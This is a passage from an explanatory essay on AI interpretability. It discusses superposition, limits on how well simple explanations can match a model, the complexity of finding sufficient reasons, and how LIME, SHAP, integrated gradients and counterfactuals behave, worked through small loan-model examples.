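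Superposition therefore helps only when concepts are rarely active together. When all five concepts were active most of the time, the toy network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in the pentagon. If concepts occur independently, two or more are active at once about 26% of the time in the 80% case and 8% in the 90% case. Networks with more internal numbers have room for far more concepts, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

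A single internal number in the log therefore no longer stands for any one concept. All five concepts contribute to the first number in the pentagon, so a value of 0.31 could come from concept 2, concept 5 or a weak concept 1.

### Do real networks work this way?

Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) gives some reason to expect that it does, because toy models that relied heavily on superposition had lower error than those that didn't, and their error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

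The main evidence was that many neurons respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the researchers who had found the standard example of superposition in an image network, withdrew that interpretation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he blames the muddled neurons in that network's late layers on flaws in its design. He found that with ordinary design improvements, and no change in size or training data, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He also estimates that about 90% of neurons in a modern language model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on what counts as one job.

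More systematic work supports this. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, wrote short descriptions of neurons in another language model. A second model, given these descriptions, could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron promotes the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when it is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The inputs look unrelated, but the output is the same. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

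Superposition may still occur elsewhere in the same networks. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that a transformer's layers use to pass on their results. Linsefors's view seems a plausible way to reconcile the findings, though the argument for it so far rests mostly on theory and toy models.

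Readable neurons would help efforts to reverse-engineer networks, but they would not provide a readable chain of reasons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active for each token (a word or part of a word) for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. MYCIN answered a WHY with a single rule, whereas a list of 286,000 neurons, even if each had a clear label, would do little to explain one token of output.

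### The complexity gap theorem

Perhaps better tools could condense such a list into something short, but *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses Kolmogorov complexity to set out a mathematical limit on how far this can go. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function *f*, written *K*(*f*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *f* on every possible input. Switching programming languages changes *K* by at most a fixed constant.

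Rao treats an explanation as a second function, *g*, which takes the same inputs as the model, *f*, and is simple enough for people to follow. By the complexity gap theorem, if *K*(*g*) < *K*(*f*) − *c*, where the constant *c* depends only on the programming language, then *g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*) for at least one input *x*. To prove this, suppose *g* agreed with *f* on every input. The short program for *g* would then also compute *f*, but *f* has no program that short, because *K*(*f*) is the length of its shortest program.

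The theorem is true, and it follows almost directly from the definition of *K*. The number of parameters does not affect *K*. If a million-parameter network always gives the same answers as the first bank's rule, it has the same complexity as the rule, and a one-line explanation can be perfect. Nobody can check how close the second bank's model comes to being this simple, because no algorithm can calculate *K* in general.

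Rao also equates Kolmogorov complexity with the least mental effort needed to understand a function. This is harder to accept, because a shorter description isn't always easier to understand. The second bank could describe its model completely by handing over the training program, the file of past loans and the random numbers used in training. That description might be much shorter than the list of parameters, but the applicant would learn nothing from it. A scorecard with thousands of arbitrary point values takes many bits to write down, yet any borrower can look up the few that apply.

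### One wrong input or many?

The theorem guarantees only that a simpler explanation is wrong for at least one input. In Rao's terms, it concerns worst-case error, the largest disagreement between *f* and *g* over all possible inputs. For a yes-or-no decision, an explanation that is wrong about one imaginary applicant has the same worst-case error as one that is wrong about every applicant. A bank would probably care more about average error over the people who actually apply.

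Rao similarly states that any explanation less complex than the model must have an average error above zero. The proof does not hold when some inputs never occur. Rao replaces *f* with a simpler function *f*′ that agrees with *f* on every input that does occur, then argues that *f*′ plus a list of corrections for the other inputs would be a shorter description of *f* than the shortest one, which is a contradiction. But the list could be long enough that this description is not shorter, so the contradiction does not follow.

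As a counterexample, suppose a bank's application form has 20 yes–no questions, one of which is whether the applicant is under 18, and the bank never accepts forms from minors. The model applies a one-line rule to adults. For each of the 524,288 possible forms from a minor, it stores an answer that somebody chose by tossing a coin. Describing this model takes about half a million bits, nearly all of them for forms the bank will never accept. The one-line rule alone is far simpler, and it matches the model on every form the bank does accept, so its average error as a description of the model is exactly zero. Even if one application in a million came from a minor, the average error would be negligible.

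Some functions resist simple explanation on average. Rao considers a function that assigns a random yes or no to each of the 2^*n* possible sets of answers to *n* yes–no questions, and concludes that any explanation much shorter than 2^*n* bits will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. Rao's proof works only for explanations up to about 18% of that length, but this is still a severe limit. It applies to functions with no pattern at all, such as a network that has memorised random labels. A model that generalises well has presumably found some pattern, so it may have a much shorter description, as in the compression bounds that Wilson cites.

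Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret and negligible error all at once. The complexity gap theorem gives this conclusion little support unless "negligible" means no error on any conceivable input. A regulator could ask for explanations that are correct for 99% of real applicants without contradicting the theorem.

### Explaining one decision at a time

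The applicant needs an explanation only of the refusal, not of the whole model. Such local explanations can be much shorter. A decision tree with 1,024 endpoints is too large for most people to take in, but if it is evenly balanced, each decision follows a path of ten questions.

Rao proves that, for a given length, the best local explanation is never worse than the best global one. Rao also claims, in a further theorem, that the required length grows only with the logarithm of *Lr*/δ, where *r* is the radius of the neighbourhood around the applicant, *L* is the fastest rate at which the score can change, and δ is the error allowed. The proof is sound when *r* is at most δ/*L*, since the score then changes so little that a constant will do. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof divides the space into many small regions and uses a program that returns the right constant for each, but it doesn't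 count the bits needed to store those constants. Where the proof does work, the explanation it provides is "applicants almost identical to you also score about 0.83", which is faithful but doesn't explain why the applicant received that score.

A more useful kind of local explanation is a *sufficient reason*, a set of the applicant's feature values that guarantees the same decision whatever values the other features take. A *minimum* sufficient reason is one with the fewest values.

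Suppose a bank gives each applicant a score of 5*a* + 3*b* + *c*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are each 1 for yes or 0 for no, and approves anyone who scores at least 5. An applicant with *a* = *b* = *c* = 1 gets a score of 9 and is approved. If *a* stays at 1 and the others vary, the score never drops below 5, so *a* = 1 is a sufficient reason by itself. It is also the smallest sufficient reason, because with nothing fixed the score can fall to 0. Although their points make *b* and *c* look as if they matter, they can never change a decision at this bank, because together they add at most 4.

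If the bank lowers its cutoff to 4, the same applicant has another sufficient reason, *b* = 1 together with *c* = 1. Researchers call this set *subset-minimal* because removing either value would leave it insufficient. It is not the minimum, because *a* = 1 is sufficient by itself.

### How hard is it to find the smallest reason?

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) examines how the work of finding a minimum sufficient reason grows with model size. It covers only models with yes–no features and decisions.

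For a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum with a cutoff as in the example, the task is easy. We start by assuming the least favourable value for every feature, then fix the applicant's values one at a time, beginning with the one that makes the most difference, and stop when the remaining features can no longer change the decision. The running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

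The path a decision tree follows to a decision is a sufficient reason for that decision, but it may include answers that didn't matter. For example, if a tree tests age first and then refuses everyone with a recent default, the path includes age even though the default alone is enough. Removing every unnecessary answer still may not give the smallest sufficient set, and finding that set is NP-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

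For a neural network, even checking a proposed reason is hard. If the reason leaves 30 binary features free, there are about a billion ways to fill them in, and any one of those combinations might reverse the decision. Finding the smallest reason means searching over sets of features and checking each set against every combination of the remaining features. This makes the problem complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that most researchers believe is harder than NP.

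Even models much smaller than typical neural networks can be hard to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows this for ensembles, which combine the votes of several models. Finding a minimum sufficient reason is already Σ₂ᵖ-complete for an ensemble of five linear classifiers, even though each classifier is easy to explain alone.

| Model | Checking a proposed reason | Finding the smallest reason |
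|---|---|---|
| One linear classifier | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| One decision tree | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Vote of linear classifiers | coNP-complete with two | Σ₂ᵖ-complete with five |
| Neural network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

(A problem is in coNP if a computer can quickly verify a "no", here by testing one combination of values that reverses the decision.)

The proof for two classifiers relies on the subset-sum problem, which is the problem of deciding whether some selection from a list of numbers adds up to an exact target. Roughly, one classifier can test whether a sum is at least the target and the other whether it is at most the target. Each test is trivial, but both pass only if the sum equals the target, and deciding whether such a selection exists is NP-complete. The difficulty comes from combining the classifiers, so simplifying each one would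 not necessarily remove it.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

These results describe how the computation grows with size for the hardest models and inputs, so they don't show that any particular bank's model is hard to explain. With 15 yes–no features, a computer can try all 32,768 combinations. Subset-sum is hard only when the numbers are very long, so a program could handle two scorecards with totals of up to 1,000 points by tabulating every reachable pair of totals. Bassan and colleagues point to earlier work that translated ensembles of trees into logical formulas and passed them to general-purpose solvers. They also found that several other kinds of explanation, though not the minimum sufficient reason, take only polynomial time for an ensemble with a fixed number of trees.

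Computational difficulty is also not the same as difficulty for a human reader. Breiman's judges had no difficulty with their tree, and would hardly have cared whether its paths were as short as possible. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that theirs is the right definition of interpretability, and their own results show that the ranking of models depends on the question asked. Decision trees are harder to explain than linear classifiers when the task is to find a minimum sufficient reason, but trees are easy and linear classifiers are hard when the task is to count the ways of filling in the missing features that lead to approval.

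Settling for a subset-minimal reason makes the task much easier. For a single decision tree, a computer can find one in polynomial time. The applicant might get three conditions where two would have been enough, which seems a minor drawback.

A more serious objection is that the definition of a sufficient reason is too strict. The guarantee covers every combination of the remaining features, including combinations no real applicant has, so one unrealistic case can add conditions to the explanation. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, note that researchers often criticise the definition because the reasons it produces can be very large. The usual remedy is to require only that the decision stays the same with a chosen probability. At the bank with a cutoff of 4, *b* = 1 leads to approval whenever *a* or *c* is also 1. If *a* and *c* are independent and each is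 equally likely to be 0 or 1, *b* = 1 is a sufficient reason at the 75% level.

The relaxed version is often no easier to compute. Even for a single decision tree, finding a subset-minimal reason of this kind is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. One difficulty is that fixing an additional feature can lower the probability as well as raise it. Bassan and colleagues show that if the reason has to hold on average over a fixed set of data instead of for one person, a computer can find a subset-minimal set of features in polynomial time, even for a neural network. From that set, the bank can learn which features its model relies on across all its applicants, but not why the model refused a particular person.

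## What do post-hoc explanation methods compute?

Sufficient reasons take a lot of computation to find because they come with a guarantee, which the explanation methods in common use drop. These methods run the trained model on altered versions of a case, or measure how steeply the output changes, and then summarise the results in a readable form. Some produce feature attributions, which give each feature a share of one output. Others produce counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. The methods compute different things, and somebody has to make choices that affect the result of each one.

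Two small models show the differences. Suppose a bank records two yes–no features for each applicant, a steady job (A) and no recent default (B). Each is true for half of all applicants, independently of the other. Model 1 outputs 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. Model 2 outputs 0.75(A + B) − 0.5, counting yes as 1 and no as 0.

| Applicant | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 1 | 1 |
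| Only one true | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither true | 0 | −0.5 |

The outputs are scores, not probabilities, so they can be negative. Both models give 1 to an applicant with both features and have an average output of 0.25.

### Partial dependence curves

A partial dependence curve shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. To draw it, the bank sets the feature to the same value for everyone in its data, leaves their other features alone, runs the model and averages the outputs. It then repeats this for the next value. The height of the curve at a value *v* is

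(1/*n*) Σ *f*(*v*, *x*ᵢ),

where *xᵢ* stands for the other features of person *i*, and the sum runs over all *n* people. For Model 1, changing A from no to yes raises the average from 0 to 0.5. For Model 2, it raises the average from −0.125 to 0.625.

The chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* in Christoph Molnar's online textbook applies the method to a random forest that predicts daily bicycle rentals. The curve rises with temperature up to about 20°C, flattens, and drops slightly around 30°C. The same chapter warns that averaging can hide a feature's effect. If a larger loan raised the score for half the applicants and lowered it equally for the other half, the curve would be flat, although loan size affected every applicant's score. Changing one feature while keeping the others fixed can also create unrealistic cases, such as a person two metres tall who weighs less than 50 kilograms.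 The training data contain no such cases, but the model's outputs for them still count towards the average.

### LIME

An applicant wants to know about one decision rather than an average. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (*local interpretable model-agnostic explanations*) in *Why Should I Trust You?* It estimates which features matter for a single case and others close to it. LIME is model-agnostic, meaning it works with any model, because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

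Molnar's chapter *LIME* shows the steps on a YouTube comment, "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", which a learned spam filter scores at 0.99. LIME makes copies of the comment with random words deleted and runs the filter on each copy. In the published sample, every copy that keeps "channel!" scores 0.99, and every copy without it scores 0.17. LIME weights each copy by its closeness to the original, so a copy missing one of the seven words has a weight of 6/7. LIME then fits a linear model to the weighted copies, with one coefficient per word. "Channel!" gets a large positive coefficient, and "visit" gets zero.

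In general, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*), with π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²).

Here *f* is the model being explained, *x* is the original case, and the sum runs over the altered copies *z*. The weight π shrinks as a copy's distance *D* from the original grows, at a rate set by the kernel width σ. The term Ω penalises long explanations, usually by limiting the number of features. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses typical settings, with 5,000 copies per case and the top ten features listed.

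LIME can expose a shortcut that a test set misses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages in an online Christianity forum from those in an atheism forum, and it was right on 94% of held-out messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were from the atheism forum.

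The kernel width is the most troublesome choice. Suppose LIME explains Model 1's decision for the applicant with A and B both true, using all four combinations of the two features equally often. With a narrow kernel, copies that lack both features get almost no weight. Switching off either feature alone lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each feature gets a coefficient close to 1. With a very wide kernel, all four copies get nearly equal weight, and the coefficients fall towards 0.5. If *D*² is the number of features switched off, each coefficient is 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), which is 0.98 for σ = 0.5 and 0.53 for σ = 3.

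Both figures are valid. In Model 1, losing B removes this applicant's whole score if A is true but has no effect if A is false, so the right average depends on which cases should count. Model 2 has no interaction, and its coefficients are 0.75 at any width. At a width of about 0.95, Model 1's coefficients are also 0.75, so a reader who saw only the coefficients could not tell the models apart.

For tables of data, the standard software sets the width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. Molnar knows of no good justification for the 0.75, and shows a case in which different widths make the same feature's effect positive, negative or zero. *s-LIME* (2022) found that explanations of a random forest trained on wine data changed drastically with the width, and that every coefficient was zero at a width of 0.1. Researchers were still debating how to set the width when *Green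 LIME* (2025) appeared. Two runs on the same case can also give different explanations, because the copies are random.

LIME's explanations also depend on how it alters the case. For images, it greys out patches of similar colour, called superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this can't explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", since the tone is not in any one patch. For tables, the software draws each feature separately from a bell curve fitted to the training data. The copies therefore centre on the average applicant instead of the person who asked, and don't preserve correlations between features. For text, it deletes words, which leaves broken sentences. *LIME-LLM* (2026) replaces the deletions with fluent rewrites, and it scored 34% to 135% higher than LIME on three text benchmarks.

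### SHAP

SHAP, short for *Shapley additive explanations*, measures how much each feature moved one output away from the model's average output. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among the players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the players.

Imagine learning an applicant's features one at a time. Before learning anything, the best guess at the output is the average. Each new fact changes the expected output, and the feature gets credit for the change. The size of the change can depend on what is already known, so SHAP averages it over every order in which the features could arrive. The share of feature *i* is

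φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

The sum runs over every set *S* of features other than *i*, *M* is the total number of features, and *v*(*S*) is the expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

For the applicant with A and B both true, the expected outputs are as follows.

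| What is known | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A is true | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| B is true | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Both are true | 1 | 1 |

Under Model 1, once A is known to be true, the output is 1 if B is also true and 0 if not, so the expected output is 0.5. Revealing A first therefore raises the expected output from 0.25 to 0.5, a change of 0.25. Revealing A second raises it from 0.5 to 1, a change of 0.5. A's share is the average of these two changes, 0.375 or 3/8. B plays the same role in the model, so it also gets 3/8. Adding both shares to the initial expected output gives the model's actual output, 0.25 + 3/8 + 3/8 = 1.

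Under Model 2, A raises the expected output by 3/8 whether it is added first or second, so its attribution is again 3/8, and so is B's. The two models have the same output for this applicant, the same average output and the same attributions.

Suppose the applicant defaults on a debt, so that B becomes false. Model 1 now outputs 0 and Model 2 outputs 0.25. With a cutoff of 0.2, Model 1 rejects the applicant and Model 2 still approves, so models with identical attributions can behave differently. From the explanation, the applicant might have expected the score to fall by B's 3/8, to 0.625, which is wrong for both models. SHAP compares knowing that B is true with *not knowing* B, but the applicant wanted to compare B being true with B being false.

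SHAP inevitably loses some information, because it condenses the four outputs of a model with two yes–no features into an average and two shares. With 20 features, it condenses about a million outputs into 21 numbers. Explaining more cases recovers some of the lost information. For an applicant with A true and B false, SHAP gives A a share of 1/8 in Model 1 and 3/8 in Model 2, so a bank that compared the two applicants' explanations would notice the difference.

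*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a more general result about methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is complete if the features' shares add up to the gap between the model's output and a baseline, and linear if a feature that takes part in no interactions gets the share it would get alone. For any moderately flexible class of models, attributions from these methods alone don't guarantee that a user will do better than random guessing at predicting how the model behaves when a feature changes. Such a guarantee requires strong assumptions about the training method or the data.

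### What it means not to know a feature

Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties: the shares add up to the output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when a change to the model increases its contribution or leaves it the same. These properties determine how to divide the credit once *v* is fixed, but most models cannot run with a feature missing, so defining *v* requires choosing what to put in its place.

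*InstaSHAP* (2025) reviews the three most popular options. The baseline version fills in missing features with a fixed reference value, the marginal version with values drawn from the whole population, and the conditional version with values drawn from people who share the applicant's known features. In the two-model example the features are independent, so the marginal and conditional versions give the same result. Using an applicant with neither feature as the baseline would instead give each feature 1/2 under Model 1 and 3/4 under Model 2. These attributions distinguish the two models, but Model 1 would then have the same attributions as a third model, (A + B)/2, which gives 0.5 to an applicant with only one feature.

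When features are correlated, the marginal and conditional versions can differ on whether a feature matters at all. Suppose A is 1 for applicants with a steady job, B is 1 for those with a clean record, and the model outputs A and ignores B. Everyone with a steady job has a clean record, and everyone without a steady job has a default. For an applicant with a steady job and a clean record, the output is 1, while the average output is 0.5. The marginal version attributes the whole 0.5 difference to A and none to B. The conditional version attributes 0.25 to each, because knowing B is enough to know A, even though B has no effect on the model's output.

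Researchers disagree about which version is better. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, and *InstaSHAP* cites work showing that the other two overemphasise the model's algebra relative to patterns in the data. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found that the conditional version is highly sensitive to sparse data and can produce counterintuitive attributions. The choice should probably depend on the question. A bank that wants to check whether its model uses B needs the marginal version, even though it involves testing applicants who don't exist. The conditional version suits someone who wants to know what B indicates about the likely score.

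The exact sum also takes too long to compute for most models, since the number of subsets doubles with every added feature. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the values with a weighted linear fit like LIME's. It replaces LIME's kernel with weights of (*M* − 1)/(*C* × *s* × (*M* − *s*)) for a copy that keeps *s* of the *M* features, where *C* is the number of ways to choose *s* features from *M*. If the fit includes every subset, these weights make it give the exact Shapley values, so there is no kernel width to choose.

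### Integrated gradients

LIME and Kernel SHAP run the model many times, which is slow when the input is an image with thousands of pixels. Explaining a neural network can take less computation, because the software that trains it can also calculate the gradient of the output, meaning how fast the output changes as each input changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses gradients to measure how much each input contributed to the difference in output between a chosen baseline and the actual case.

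The gradient at the case itself can mislead. Take the function *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output is 1 only because *x* has increased. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the case *x*. The share of input *i* is

(*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*′) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ* dα,

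where *F* is the network and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives *x* a share of 1, the full change in output. The shares always add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′).

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a series of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, and *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses 64. The method does not help with a random forest, because the forest's output changes in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. When applied to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, the method revealed that the network had learned to use the name "charles" as a cue for yes–no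 questions.

For images, the usual baseline is a black image. A pixel that is black in the input image then has *xᵢ* − *xᵢ*′ = 0 and gets no credit, even if the network recognised the object by its dark outline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. An image of random noise also fits that description, but it would give black pixels some credit.

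The line from baseline to case can also pass through inputs that never occur. Suppose one network computes A × B and another computes max(0, A + B − 1). Both match Model 1 for every real applicant, since A and B are always 0 or 1. If the baseline sets both features to 0.5, their population average, each feature gets 3/8 for the first network and 1/2 for the second. The difference comes entirely from how the networks treat values between 0 and 1, which no real applicant has.

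Even with the same baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. Suppose a function outputs the smaller of two inputs, and the baseline is zero for both. When *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to *x*₁, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective". Other researchers later found counterexamples to claims that integrated gradients are the only method satisfying certain axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repairs these claims with four new sets of axioms, but this gives people a reason to prefer the method only if they have a reason to want those axioms.

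### Counterfactual explanations

A refused applicant may care less about shares of a score than about what would have changed the decision. A counterfactual explanation names some features and the values they would have needed, with everything else unchanged, for the model to return a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000.

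To find one, a computer searches for the input *x*′ that solves

min over *x*′, max over λ: λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′),

where *y*′ is the desired output and *d* measures how far the new input is from the real one. The computer raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. This is training in reverse. Training keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the parameters, whereas this search keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the example.

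Counterfactuals distinguish the two models, which SHAP could not do. With a cutoff of 0.2, an applicant with both features would lose the loan under Model 1 by losing either feature, but under Model 2 only by losing both.

The answer depends on the distance *d*. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average and their score on the law school admission test (LSAT). They then asked what changes to these inputs would give each student an average prediction. One white student with a below-average prediction had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3.

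| How distance is measured | Grade average needed | Test score needed |
|---|---|---|
| Squared differences | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, adjusted for each feature's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, adjusted for each feature's spread | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The first row is absurd because grade averages normally stop at about 4. Grades vary over a much smaller range than test scores, so unless the measure adjusts for this, a huge change in grades counts as a small one. Wachter and colleagues prefer the last measure because it tends to change few features, which keeps the explanation short, and in this example it leaves the grade average unchanged.

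For the two black students in the sample, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which is good evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the predictions were independent of race, because it describes only one of possibly several ways to change the output.

A useful counterfactual must do more than stay close to the original case. In image recognition, the same kind of search produces adversarial examples, which are pictures with changes too slight for people to notice that the network puts in a different class. *counterfactuals* (Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a software package of that name, therefore lists several further properties. A counterfactual should change few features, describe a realistic case, and leave alone what a person cannot change, such as their country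 of birth. Ideally it should also respect cause and effect, but most methods ignore this because the causes are rarely known. These aims can conflict, and several counterfactuals may be equally good, so the paper recommends offering a set of them. One simple method in the package avoids unrealistic cases by returning the most similar real people in the data who got the desired result.

A counterfactual may not tell an applicant how to get the loan. A counterfactual about income assumes that nothing else changes, but someone who raises their income by changing jobs also has less time in their current job. Dandl and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals without causal knowledge are generally unsuitable for recourse, the action a person is told will reverse an unfavourable decision. The bank may also have retrained its model by the time the applicant returns.

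### Explanations without retraining

None of these methods changes the model. Lundberg and Lee describe an older technique, Shapley regression, that hid a feature by training a new model without it. It required a separate model for every subset of the features, and the results described all of these models instead of the one in use. Filling in the missing values from existing data removed the need for retraining. Partial dependence, LIME and Kernel SHAP need only the ability to run the model, and integrated gradients also needs the model's gradients.

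Post-hoc explanations took only modest computing time even at the start. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a decision by a forest of 1,000 trees, although explaining one by a large image network took about ten minutes. A bank could follow Breiman's advice, train whatever model predicted best, and then produce a short list of reasons for each refusal. It could even replace the forest with a neural network and keep the same format for its letters to applicants. If post-hoc methods worked well enough, nobody would have to give up accuracy for explanations. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, described the attraction as keeping the predictive power of complex models while gaining insight into them. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) gives much the same reason for the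 methods' continued popularity.

Molnar, König and colleagues also showed how easily people can misread feature attributions. They trained a model to predict random numbers from 20 random features. SHAP assigned importance to the features, which was correct because the model was using them. But none of the features had anything to do with the target, so anyone who took the attributions as facts about the world would have been wrong about all 20.

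*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that post-hoc methods, which leave the model unchanged, can succeed but cannot guarantee it, because standard training does nothing to tie a model's outputs to variables that people could use in an explanation. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also warn that a post-hoc explanation may not reflect the true basis of a prediction. MYCIN explained its advice from its own rules, but LIME fits a second function to a sample of the model's outputs, so someone has to measure that function's fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the model's behaviour.

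## How much of a model's behaviour do post-hoc explanations convey?

A good explanation of how a model uses its features should let someone predict the model's output for a new case. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) used this idea to measure the fidelity of explanations. They rebuilt models' predictions from explanations alone and compared them with the models' actual predictions on cases not used in training. The study covers 13 real data sets, on subjects from wine quality to email spam, and four kinds of model: random forests, gradient boosting (a sum of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it), neural networks, and support vector machines (which score a case by its similarity to selected training cases).

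### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

Partial dependence is the simplest method to test this way. For each case, Selbæk and Hammer start with the model's average output, then add the amount by which each feature's curve is above or below that average at the case's value. They fit only the overall level, because a second learned model could pick up patterns that the explanation doesn't contain. They do the same with accumulated local effects (ALE), a related method that changes a feature only within narrow intervals, for people whose real values already fall within them. This avoids most unrealistic cases.

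SHAP and LIME explain one case at a time, so Selbæk and Hammer first had to combine the explanations into curves. They sorted the explained cases into 20 groups by the value of a feature and averaged that feature's attributions within each group. LIME's coefficients are slopes, so they multiplied each one by the distance between the feature's value and its mean.

The score is R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the rebuilt predictions reproduce. A perfect copy scores 1, always predicting the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

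| Explanation | Curves added as they are | Each curve rescaled to fit the model |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

SHAP's curves reproduced about four fifths of the variation. LIME gains most from rescaling because its software shrinks the coefficients towards zero. Its curves have roughly the right shape but are too flat, so a reader who takes its numbers literally will underestimate how much each feature matters. The gap between ALE and partial dependence is small enough to be due to chance.

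Two controls support the scores. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, SHAP's score fell to −0.416 and partial dependence's to −0.654, so the measure responds to an explanation's content. They also grouped and averaged the model's own outputs, without using any explanation. After rescaling, these averages scored 0.781, lower than every explanation except LIME. SHAP scored only 0.042 higher, a small gain for the extra computation.

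### What a sum of curves leaves out

Interactions between features account for part of the loss. The bank's Model 1 outputs 1 for an applicant with both a steady job (A) and no recent default (B), and 0 for everyone else. Each feature is true for half the applicants, independently of the other. The average output is 0.25, and each feature's partial dependence curve is 0.25 above that average when the feature is true and 0.25 below it when the feature is false.

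| Applicant | Model 1 | Sum of curves | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| Only one true | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Neither true | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

The squared error is 1/16 for every applicant and the variance of the output is 3/16, so R² is 2/3. No other pair of curves gives a higher R². Among applicants with a steady job, and among those without one, half have an error of +0.25 and half have −0.25. Moving A's curve up or down would add more squared error for one half than it removed for the other, and the same is true of B's curve.

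Selbæk and Hammer prove the general version. Any model can be written as

*f*(*x*) = average + Σ *c*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + interactions,

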